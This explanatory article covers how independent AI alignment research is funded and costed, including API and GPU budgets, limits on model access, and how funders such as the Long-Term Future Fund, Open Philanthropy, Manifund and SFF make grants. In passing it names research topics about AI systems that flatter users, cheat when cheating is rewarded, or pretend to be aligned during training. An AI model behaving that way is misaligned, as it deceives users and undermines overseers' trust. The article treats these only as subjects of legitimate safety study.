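# Small grants, cheap compute and API access in independent alignment research

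## What an independent alignment project costs

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and how to detect when they don't. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which runs a grant fund for the field, describes the goal as AI systems that are "beneficial, reliable and remain under human control at every step". Some of the work is mathematics or argument and needs little besides a researcher's time. Much of the rest is experimental. For example, a researcher might test whether a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, flatters its users or cheats on a task when cheating is rewarded.

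The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models available at a given date, have their own alignment teams. The best known of these frontier laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. University groups, small nonprofits, and people living on grants or stipends, alone or in loose teams, also do alignment research. An independent researcher is someone who does this research outside a frontier laboratory and without an institution's computing cluster. A small nonprofit with a few salaried staff is a borderline case.

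Nobody seems to have a good count of independent researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 tally, covers about six months of writers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and puts about 80 people in an "other" category. That category also included academics and participants in training programmes, so the number of independent researchers was lower.

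What independent researchers can usefully do depends on the resources they can get. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to UK AISI's fund and said that work requiring frontier models and a lot of compute is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". It also said that the labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research, such as conceptual, theoretical and exploratory work. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of who should do which work, but its claim about frontier models and compute largely describes who owns the hardware.

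### Studying behaviour and studying internals

Most of an experiment's computing cost depends on whether the experimenter studies the text a model generates or the internal numbers used to generate it.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning led to its answer is to have it work through a problem step by step, insert a mistake into one of the steps and let the model carry on from there. If the final answer hardly ever changes, the written steps probably had little effect on it. Ethan Perez, who in 2023 was supervising four projects by researchers at universities and in a mentoring programme, described this test in *4 different projects*, his funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it uses a lot of text because the model has to write out its reasoning again for each position of the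 mistake.

Researchers usually run this kind of experiment through an API, a paid interface that lets a program send text to a company's model and receive its output. Companies charge by the token, a unit of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts at roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Input tokens (what the researcher sends) and output tokens (what the model writes) have separate prices, and Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on every model it lists.

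In an agentic run, the model attempts a long task with tools, such as writing and testing a program. It rereads a growing record of the run at each step, so input tokens accumulate faster than the length of the task would suggest. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs about 70 cents. That is a light session, and an experiment may need hundreds of runs.

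Research on a model's internals starts with its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. When text goes in, the computer combines it with the weights layer by layer, and the intermediate results are the model's activations. A researcher who has the weights can record the activations, look for a pattern that appears when the model states something false, suppress that pattern and see whether the output changes. An ordinary API does not allow any of this, so the researcher needs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run, inspect and alter. The hardware is usually a rented graphics processor (GPU), and its use is measured in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour).

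Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model on a rented GPU, but they can fine-tune a company's closed model only if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

Writers on AI auditing use the terms black-box and white-box access for roughly the same divide. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs, and white-box access as access to weights, activations and gradients (a gradient measures how the output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly). They argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks on the model, more thorough interpretation of it, and fine-tuning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum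 any auditor should have, arguing that repeated queries give concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two positions are broadly compatible, because queries show what a model does under the prompts an auditor tries, but not why it does it or what it would do under other prompts.

### The budget

The cost of a project is a short sum:

budget = (months × monthly living cost) + (GPU-hours × hourly price) + (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + overhead

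Overhead is what a host organisation charges for holding the money, running payroll and writing reports. Foresight Institute's Secure AI Grant, for instance, allows overhead of up to 10% of direct research costs. A person who receives a grant directly may have no overhead.

The illustrative figures below are for one person working for six months on a mix of API experiments and small-model experiments, with no overhead.

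| Item | Calculation | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time | 6 months × $6,000 | $36,000 | 95.8% |
| Computing | 300 GPU-hours × $3.99 | $1,197 | 3.2% |
| Input tokens | 50 million × $4 per million | $200 | 0.5% |
| Output tokens | 10 million × $20 per million | $200 | 0.5% |
| Total | | $37,597 | 100% |

The token prices are Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5. The GPU price falls between the $2.69 and $4.39 that Runpod, a rental company, lists for one current type of GPU on its cheaper and more expensive services. The quantities are respectable for one person. 300 GPU-hours will run a single GPU continuously for twelve and a half days, and the tokens cover 25,000 prompts of about 1,500 words each, with answers of about 300 words. The total is also close to the size of a typical grant. According to the totals in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Long-Term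 Future Fund, a charitable fund that has paid many independent researchers, made 327 grants averaging about $37,000 in the 16 months to April 2023, though it also funds much work outside alignment.

About 96% of the money covers the researcher's living costs, so the monthly rate affects the total far more than anything else, and it varies a great deal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who in 2017 set aside about $120,000 to fund independent work, offered $10,000 a month in *Funding for alignment research* (2017). At that rate the example project costs $61,597. An applicant in Buenos Aires budgeted $1,500 a month in Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*, which would bring the total down to $10,597, with 85% going to the researcher. By comparison, Anthropic's half-price batch processing, for requests that can wait, saves at most $200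 in the example. Overhead at 10% of everything, if a funder allowed it on living costs too, would add $3,760, more than twice the combined bill for computing and tokens.

Real budgets follow the same pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi, who was moving from theoretical computer science into alignment, $60,000 for a year of independent research, or $5,000 a month. It gave John Wentworth $35,000 to test whether different minds arrive at the same abstractions. The fund's *May 2021* report (2021) lists both grants. Another applicant on Manifund asked for $11,256 in living expenses and $1,273 for computing, though that budget was for a career change rather than a research project.

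The 4% matters because different parts of the budget come from different sources, and money for one part often cannot be spent on another. A student's stipend pays the rent, and a university may not let the student spend part of it on tokens. Perez's four projects had ideas and eleven full-time researchers, but a shortage of computing and API credits (a prepaid or donated allowance for API use) was holding up the work. Within days of a message from Perez that they were "majorly bottlenecked" on both, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had a budget from Manifund to award on his own judgement, funded them.

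According to the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report, fund manager Adam Gleave found that the University of Cambridge lab David Krueger was joining had about two GPUs per student, spread across small servers and workstations. A student there told him that the shortage limited the experiments they could attempt and wasted their time.

Wasted time is the expensive part. In the same report, Gleave estimated what an extra hour of a junior safety researcher's work was worth to the fund. He would gladly pay $50, lean towards paying $100 and lean against paying $200, though he said the right figure could be four times higher or lower depending on the person. At $50, an hour of the researcher's time is worth about 12.5 GPU-hours at the example's price. The whole $1,597 for computing and tokens equals a little over a week of the $6,000 salary. Doubling that budget would be worth the money if it saved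 two weeks of waiting.

Some funders have built programmes around this. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, made 77 quick grants worth a little over $50,000 in total, most of them a few hundred dollars for computing and API credits. It looks for work already in progress and for "a specific cost that's the bottleneck". UK AISI lists cash for salaries and expenses separately from computing credits, and one award can include both. These proportions apply to projects that use models sparingly, and heavy use of agentic runs on the newest models can change them a lot.

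### What money does not buy

The formula has a price for every line, which is realistic only if somebody is willing to sell each item. A project can buy time, computing and tokens, but it can't always buy permission to inspect a model, fine-tune it or test it in the ways that matter for safety.

A grant cannot buy the weights of a closed model, because the company does not offer them to API customers at any price. Sometimes the company does not offer general use of the model either. LM Market Cap's *Anthropic API Pricing*, a price-comparison page, at one point listed a new Anthropic tier above Opus with no announced price and with access only through a programme called Project Glasswing. A researcher outside the programme could not use that tier, even with a full grant.

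Even when a researcher has paid for access, testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means sending prompts that the company's rules forbid. In 2024 a group of 23 authors found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into a model's vulnerabilities, according to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action as long as they followed the company's rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbour would keep the company from suspending their accounts for their research.

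The authors accepted that the companies had a reason for their terms, because the same rules deter people who want to misuse the models. Several companies also ran access programmes for researchers. The conference version of the paper, *Position* (2024), calls these programmes an inadequate substitute because they admit a narrow set of people, have too little funding and depend on the company whose product is being tested. That dependence is the hardest of the three problems to fix with better administration. A researcher whose account exists at the company's discretion has a motive to avoid findings the company will dislike, whether or not the company would ever act on them. Fear of suspension can stop a project without any suspension taking place, which also makes the damage hard to measure.

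Using an open-weight model avoids most of this. Once the weights are on the researcher's rented machine, nobody has to approve each experiment and nobody can close the account, though a licence may still set some conditions. But someone who wants to know whether the newest closed model deceives its users, and studies a small open one instead, needs to show that the findings apply to the closed model too. The access researchers are permitted therefore affects which questions they can study directly, and a larger grant does not change that.

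### When a resource made a result possible

Funders and grantees often say that a grant made a piece of work possible. Testing that claim means asking what would have happened without the grant, computing time or API credits. If the work would have happened later, the resource deserves credit for the time it saved. If someone else would have funded or done the work, the resource mostly freed another funder's money. It deserves credit for the whole result only if the work would not have happened at all without it.

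Gleave applied this strictly to his own fund, the Long-Term Future Fund. When it had supported people in PhD programmes, he expected that it had most often "merely accelerated their entry", since most talented applicants find other funding. He made an exception for Amon Elders, who received $250,000 for a doctorate. Elders was ineligible for most of the usual sources, and waiting for the rest would have delayed him by a year. The fund also granted $200,000 to the Cambridge laboratory. It thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund would probably want to support the laboratory too, so it arranged to get back the first $120,000 of any award from that fund. Manifund uses a rough rule for the same problem. It reasons that an organisation that has raised more than $1 million should already be visible to large funders, so grants to it are less exciting than grants to unknown people.

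Perez's projects are harder to classify. The complaint about the bottleneck came before the results, so it is better evidence than a thank-you note written afterwards. But Aschenbrenner also wrote that he was trying to get API credits from OpenAI before committing more money, so at least part of the computing might have come from elsewhere, probably later. These projects, like nearly all of this kind, also needed both the researchers' time and the tokens. If neither had a substitute, removing either one would have stopped the work, so each passes the test in full. Credit assigned this way can add up to more than 100%, and a funder who paid for the tokens can truthfully say that the work depended on them even though it paid for only a small part of the work.

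Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* makes the boldest claim, that a single grant repays the $5.2 million Manifund had distributed through regranting to date. In August 2023 four people used $143,000 of Manifund's money to give Timaeus its initial funding. Timaeus is a borderline case here because it was a small research nonprofit. It grew, merged with another organisation called Resolution and won a $160 million grant from the large funder Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats its early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculates that the stake would have grown 53 times to $7.6 million. This calculation measures Timaeus's growth but doesn't show whether it would have found its first $143,000 elsewhere. That four separate people wanted to fund it suggests that a fifth might have, though large funders are slow to back new groups with no record. If Timaeus would otherwise have started six months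 later, the grant bought six months of its work, which may still have been a very good use of $143,000.

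## Applying to the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made grants to individuals and small projects from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It was one of several funds under EA Funds, which came out of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants, worth just under $35 million in total. Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave about the same amount to AI safety in an average month of that year, based on estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The LTFF was usually easier for someone working alone to approach, because anyone could fill in its form and its managers were used to requests for a few thousand dollars.

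### From the form to the payment

The LTFF originally took applications in rounds. In 2021 it switched to rolling applications, and EA Funds said it would consider requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. Someone whose stipend had run out could now apply at any time instead of waiting for the next round.

Fund managers turned some applications down at a first look, which grantmakers call a desk rejection. One manager then took charge of each remaining application and, depending on the case, read the applicant's earlier work, interviewed them or asked people in the field for references. Other managers could score the proposal too. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, John Wentworth's grant got the highest possible score from four of the six managers, a lower one from the fifth and no score from the sixth. The managers funded proposals whose ratings cleared a "bar", which they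 raised when money was short.

The six managers in early 2021 were Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, Adam Gleave, Oliver Habryka and three temporary guest managers. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, explains in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the LTFF relied largely on part-timers by design, because it wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. But such people have limited time to read applications and answer emails.

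Gleave's write-up of a $41,869 grant to an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford shows how the managers used rough cost-benefit estimates. The student was living on £15,000 a year and planned to spend the grant on home office equipment, a cleaning service and other things that free up working time. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would buy a student in that position between two and eight more productive hours a week, or roughly 100 to 400 hours a year, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. His scale for valuing a junior researcher's time also ran from $50 to $200 an hour, so the spending was clearly worth it at the lowest cost and probably not at the highest. He also favoured people already in the field because a bigger field spends more of its time communicating. He would rather have ten researchers producing 1.1 units of research each than eleven producing one unit each.

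The fund's managers wrote out estimates of this kind for only a minority of grants, between 5% and 20% by one manager's guess in 2023. Another manager described comparing each proposal with a "breakeven" grant, roughly the weakest one still worth making. If a proposal cost three times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether it would do more good than three breakeven grants.

The managers also had to decide how much to pay people. In the 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka gave his rule of thumb as industry pay minus 30%. He wanted to avoid losing good people to industry without attracting applicants who saw a grant as easy money with little supervision. He also thought that self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Under these rules, someone who could earn $150,000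 in industry would get $105,000 as an employee, or between $126,000 and $147,000 if self-employed. Habryka was no longer sure of the rule by then. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to effective altruism, had collapsed in late 2022, and he thought lower stipends might help the fund survive the next shock, though it would lose some talented people.

Payment could lag behind approval. Habryka used the rule to set a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher the fund had supported several times. When the report came out, the fund had approved the grant but not paid it. Parikh later wrote that grants to individuals were among the legally complex ones, and that many such grants took a disproportionate amount of time.

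The Long-Term Future Fund published its grants with the recipients' agreement. It showed each write-up to the grantee first, and in 2021 it made public reports optional (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021, *July 2021*). Of the 327 grantees in the 2023 report, 52 asked not to have a public report. Their grants averaged about $27,000, much less than the rest.

### What the fund managers looked for

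Adam Shimi's year of independent research is one of the better documented cases. He had finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had posted on the Alignment Forum since. Gleave particularly liked his literature review on goal-directedness, the question of what it means to say a system pursues a goal. Gleave thought that universities and corporate labs both under-reward work that organises what others have written.

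Gleave nevertheless set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research, because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's doctorate suggested that he could make progress with little oversight. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, was also mentoring him for about an hour a week. Shimi wanted a job at an organisation but had struggled to find one during the pandemic, so the grant would support him while he looked. Gleave's main worry was that Shimi's earlier papers had drawn only six citations. Hubinger was a guest manager of the fund at the time and stayed out of the vote and the final discussion.

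The fund had supported Joe Collman in November 2019 and September 2020, and in 2021 it gave him a further $35,000 to work on amplification, a family of methods for helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a related proposal called debate, AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. Collman had found a new problem with debate and suggested a way around it, in which one part of the debater doesn't know certain things that the other part knows. Gleave found the idea promising but couldn't assess it properly because Collman had not yet written it up in detail. Gleave wrote that he would usually expect a clear record of successful projects after several years of funding. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the research was high-risk, but warned that concrete output would count for more next time.

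Other managers used different standards. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of most of Turner's research but still funded him, partly because Turner had got more out of an approach than Habryka thought possible. He thought it was more important to reward work that proves a funder wrong than work whose effects the funder already expects. He also gave Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for alignment, $100,000 to cover half her stipend for two years. MIRI paid the other half. He relied mostly on references and her contributions to online discussions. He had engaged little with the central theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way.

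An applicant's chances probably depended a good deal on which manager picked up the application. Someone with unfinished ideas and no mentor would have found Gleave's standards harder to meet than Habryka's, and neither manager would have been easy to persuade without earlier work to show.

### The odds of getting a grant

The best figures cover January 2022 to April 2023, when, according to Bergal and colleagues, the LTFF recommended $13.0 million in grants and paid out $12.16 million through 327 grants, averaging about $37,000. It accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50.0% of those that passed initial screening. These rates imply that the managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. The median response time was 29 days.

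That is fast for a grant, but half the applicants waited longer. One applicant wrote publicly in 2023 that they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails.

Grants also became harder to get during those 16 months. Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Money became scarcer, and at the end of 2022 the managers raised their standard for funding. They estimated that 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year would not have met it. At the start of July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, having spent about $1 million a month that spring. It put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the new standard on hold until it could raise more. A good proposal in mid-2023 therefore had a much lower chance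 of being funded than the 37.4% suggests, and some applicants apparently did not know about the hold.

### How the LTFF came to close

Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and both sides wanted that share to fall. To ease the change, Open Philanthropy agreed to match small donors' gifts two to one, up to $3.5 million in total. The EA Funds team reported in December 2023 that donors had used up the matching funds.

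In 2025 EA Funds merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism and announced a pause in grantmaking for June and July. Manifund found 20 Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grants for the whole of 2025, worth $1,156,340, which is less than the fund had paid out every two months in 2022 and early 2023.

In April 2026 the LTFF said that it was hiring new leadership and was in a "transitional period", which Manifund reported to applicants in an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Four months later the fund managers decided to step back and close the fund. Parikh gave several reasons. AI safety had few other funders when the LTFF started, but now it had many. The managers thought their other work would do more good. The grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and people working close to policy, often created legal or reputational risk for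 CEA, so over time he had come to shape what he would consider around what CEA could handle.

The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, to be spent mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant platform. They used the other $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which Lowe Lundin runs full-time. Parikh and his colleagues chose a new name because they thought the LTFF's record belonged to the people who had run it.

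The successor fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, and individuals can apply at any time. The stated response time is six to eight weeks, but the application form carries a warning that responses are currently slower. By the start of November 2026 the fund had published no grants, though EA Funds' grants database did not yet cover the relevant quarter for any of its funds. Independent researchers can therefore still apply for small grants, but they have no record yet from which to judge their odds.

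### Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The couple still provides most of its funding. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the new name reflects its growing work with other donors. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports.

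Open Philanthropy usually finds grants through its own research. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes three routes to a grant. Some grants start as proposals, submitted through a call or otherwise, which staff often reshape. Others renew earlier grants, and staff look especially for ways to expand the best performers. For the rest, staff identify a gap, recruit a founder to fill it and help the founder start an organisation. Muehlhauser says that his colleagues have shifted towards this last route, even though it takes the most staff time per dollar, and that they closed one call for proposals to make room for it.

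He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. At the LTFF's average grant of $37,000, that would take about 800 grants, nearly as many as the LTFF made in its whole existence. This is probably the main reason a large funder doesn't deal with many individuals directly, whatever it thinks of their work.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that staff time was the real limit, because he could name five established organisations that could use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that such groups might have received a grant recently, want money from other sources, be able to use more money well but not well enough to justify a grant, or be waiting for staff to look at them. If established organisations have to wait for staff, an unknown applicant asking for $40,000 is unlikely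 to be reviewed sooner.

The most accessible opening for technical researchers was Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which ran early that year and offered about $40 million over five months, with more available if the proposals were good enough. It listed 21 research areas, including attempts to make models misbehave, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, and uses of models' internal activations. Grants would typically run from $50,000 to $5 million. They could cover salaries for a single project of six months to two years, a new academic laboratory or a new organisation. They could also cover research expenses alone, such as API use, rented computing and human-generated data. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some of these requests faster than the rest.

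Applicants first sent Open Philanthropy a 300-word expression of interest, which it expected to answer within two weeks. Those invited to continue submitted a research plan, a timeline and a budget. Small grants would probably require only a short video call after that, while larger ones needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy expected to decide roughly two months after receiving the full proposal, and payment had to wait for legal checks. The call closed on April 15, 2025, but the form stayed open for another three months for applicants revising their first submission and for late applicants, who faced a higher bar.

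Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and it encouraged applicants to avoid both if they had a choice. Shimi's attempt to define goal-directedness would probably have counted as conceptual work. An independent researcher with a well-defined experiment on a language model had a much better chance. By November 2026 the open calls were for field-building, such as training programmes and events, and for founders of new organisations asking for at least $200,000. Neither obviously suits one person who wants six months' pay to run an experiment.

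Some of Open Philanthropy's money reaches individuals through other organisations. It funded part of the LTFF's budget, and it gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that uses the money for grants to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says that it can consider only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has too few people to evaluate applications. The four grantees named there all work at universities, including Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich and Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley. In September 2026 Coefficient also handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it. Coefficient had already granted BlueDot, which makes small grants for computing and API credits, $25.6 million for general support over three years.

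### How large the funders are

Manifund's digest gives a rough comparison for 2025. The other two funders in the table are the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that focuses on academic research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $409 million | 232 | about $1.8 million |
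| SFF | about $34 million | 88 | about $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | 27 | about $370,000 |
| LTFF | about $1.2 million | 20 | about $58,000 |

These figures are estimates, and the one for Coefficient is the least reliable. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly, so the total may include some work outside AI. It also omits grants missing from the public database, including one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Earlier in 2026, Manifund had counted 226 Coefficient grants and guessed that the LTFF gave about $3 million. The lower LTFF figure is more reliable because two separate EA Funds records match it exactly.

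In 2025, Coefficient gave several hundred times as much money as the LTFF but made only about twelve times as many grants. Total spending on AI safety is therefore a poor guide to the funding a lone researcher can get, because it can grow by hundreds of millions of dollars while the number of $40,000 grants falls.

The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund, also works mostly with larger teams. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It funded 60, at most 7.5% of applicants, compared with the LTFF's 37.4%. The fund has £27 million, so the awards can't average more than £450,000. Applicants included mathematicians, economists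 and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. But UK AISI counts them by institution, and the three projects it describes come from LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, from economists at Yale and MIT, and from physicists at Stanford. An unaffiliated person would have done better to join a team like these than to apply alone.

### Whether the LTFF's grants worked

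Most of what the fund published about results comes from managers writing again about people they had funded before. Turner has the best record in these reports. Between 2020 and 2023 the fund approved five grants to him or to a team he led, worth about $427,000 in total. One of them supported work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations. Habryka thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years. He also regretted the academic style of Turner's papers on why AI systems might seek power, which had led readers to overestimate the strength of their results, and believed Turner regretted it too.

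Not every grant the fund listed led to a finished project, which is ordinary in research funding. In early 2021 the fund gave David Reber $3,273 to build on a theoretical design for a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, had worked on. A few months later Reber had stopped working with Cohen, and the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, never took up a $10,000 grant for a competition to measure wellbeing.

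Linchuan Zhang, another fund manager, publicly reassessed one of his own decisions. In early 2022 the fund paid three people $200,000 over four months to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Zhang soon felt very good about the grant, but by June 2023 he was more confused about its total value, partly because $200,000 had become much harder to replace. He was still broadly glad that the site existed. One of the three founders, Austin Chen, later started Manifund, which has since funded alignment researchers. Zhang had originally supported the grant to get three good engineers working together on useful projects, so his reasoning arguably turned out right, though not in the way he had planned.

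All this evidence comes from the people who chose the grants. A renewal shows that a manager was satisfied, but managers may be slow to see their own mistakes. When asked in 2023 about grants that paid people to learn new skills, the fund said its light internal checks looked encouraging but it had little data on outcomes several years later. It was trying to bring in outside groups for a proper review, to reduce bias.

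A few detailed stories would be a poor basis for judgement even if the managers were impartial. EA Funds expects most of the successor's grants to produce little or nothing, and "the occasional home run" to make up for the rest. If the LTFF's results followed the same pattern, its value depended on a handful of its 820 grants, and any estimate depends heavily on whether the evaluator includes them. A fair test would have to follow up every grant in some period, including those without public reports, and check whether the biggest successes needed the money. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to an outside evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. The new fund will be less than a year old by then, so the evaluators will learn more about how it chooses grants than about what the grants achieved.

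### Complaints about this way of funding research

Living on short grants is insecure. Collman received three in under two years, and Turner had to reapply to the fund every year for several years. The median wait is 29 days and some waits are much longer, so someone on a six-month grant needs to start the next application by about the fourth month, when there may be little to show. The managers' best argument for short grants comes from Gleave's doubts about isolated researchers, since a renewal requires somebody to check on the work. But a yearly check could still leave the researcher two years of security, as Kosoy's grant did. EA Funds itself now says that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead.

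Most applicants got little feedback. The detailed write-ups are unusually frank, and Collman could read exactly what would count against him next time, but most grantees got only a line in a list. Habryka praised Turner's work but said he had neither the space nor the time to explain how it had changed his mind. The last narrative report covers grants up to March 2024. The Transformative AI Fund has promised quarterly reports with a selection of write-ups, the first before the end of 2026.

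The managers also worried about relying on one large donor. Bergal worked for Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund, which got nearly half its money from Open Philanthropy. She told readers that her write-ups gave her personal views and that a decision by one funder did not indicate an applicant's chances with the other. This addressed the overlap in staff but not the fund's financial dependence. The matching offer, itself an Open Philanthropy grant, was meant to bring in other donors and did so for a while.

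Personal connections can also affect grant decisions. Shimi's mentor was a guest manager of the fund that paid him, and Kosoy's grant rested largely on what other people said about her. Hubinger withdrew from the Shimi decision, which is the standard remedy. It works when one manager has a tie that the others lack, but it helps much less in a field so small that most of the managers know most of the serious applicants. When the LTFF closed, Lightcone waived its fees on the leftover money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka both managed the fund and had started the platform. A commenter replied that fees were the lesser problem, because many recipients would be friends and former colleagues of the people giving the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

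Parikh wanted the successor to keep a well-known place where people with promising early projects could apply at any time without an introduction. A manager might still trust familiar names more, but with an open application form, someone also sees the unfamiliar ones. FAR.AI's nomination rule excludes those applicants before anyone has read their work.

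## Fast and delegated grants from Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and others

Several smaller funders have tried to pay researchers faster than a committee can, usually by letting one person decide. Manifund gives experts their own budgets, and BlueDot Impact pays small bills that are holding up a project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), Jaan Tallinn's main channel for grants, combines quick decisions by individuals with a slower round in which several evaluators compare the applications. Lightspeed Grants, which ran once in 2023, and Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, both grew out of SFF's method.

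### The S-Process

Donors who like the same project each have a reason to wait, because if someone else funds it, they can spend their own money on something that only they care about. Oliver Habryka, the former LTFF manager who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, calls this "donor chicken". It hurts the applicant most, because a project can go unfunded for months even when several donors are willing to fund it.

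SFF's remedy is the S-Process, short for "simulation process". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes it, Recommenders, who judge the applications, draw a curve for each one showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. A Recommender might think that a researcher's first $40,000 is very valuable because it covers six months of work, and that the next $40,000 is worth much less. Software then cycles through the Recommenders, each time giving some money to the application that Recommender values most, given what it has already received.

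The Recommenders look at the result, vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and redraw their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funders also draw curves, which set how much money should be allocated according to each Recommender's advice. In 2023 the funders could also adjust the final amounts.

SFF designed the S-Process to favour projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everybody finds acceptable, so it doesn't average the Recommenders' opinions. This design helps unusual research by unknown people if one of the Recommenders likes it.

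When two funders at Lightcone Commons want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want to give in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, one funder might have $300,000 to give and be willing to give a certain researcher up to $40,000, while another has $200,000 and would give the same researcher up to $60,000.

| | Funder A | Funder B | Researcher receives |
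|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the round | $300,000 | $200,000 | |
| Would give if alone | $40,000 | $60,000 | |
| Share of the first $40,000 | $24,000 | $16,000 | $40,000 |
| Share of the next $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Final payment | $24,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |

If the funders had acted separately, they might have sent the researcher a total of $100,000, or each might have waited for the other and sent nothing. Under the rule, they send a total of $60,000. This leaves funder A with $16,000 and funder B with $24,000, which the software moves to the next project on each funder's list.

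In 2023, Lightspeed Grants split overlapping funding equally between evaluators, regardless of their budgets. Each evaluator spent as if they were the only funder, the software refunded the duplicated money in equal shares, and the evaluators spent their refunds on their next choices. The software repeated these steps until there was almost nothing to refund. If A and B had been evaluators under that rule, A would have paid $20,000 and B $40,000.

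Funders can game both versions. If funder A wants the researcher funded but leaves the name off its list, funder B pays the whole $60,000 and A saves $24,000. An evaluator who has served in four SFF rounds says such tricks are possible but obvious to the other participants. At Lightcone Commons the participants can normally see each other's lists, so this protection probably works while they are few and know one another, but it would be weaker in a large group of strangers.

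### Grants paid before the round ends

An S-Process round takes months, so SFF lets selected people make speculation grants in the meantime. A speculation grant is an early payment that one person approves alone. When the round ends, SFF compares it with the round's award, and the applicant gets whichever is larger:

total received = the larger of (speculation grant, round award)

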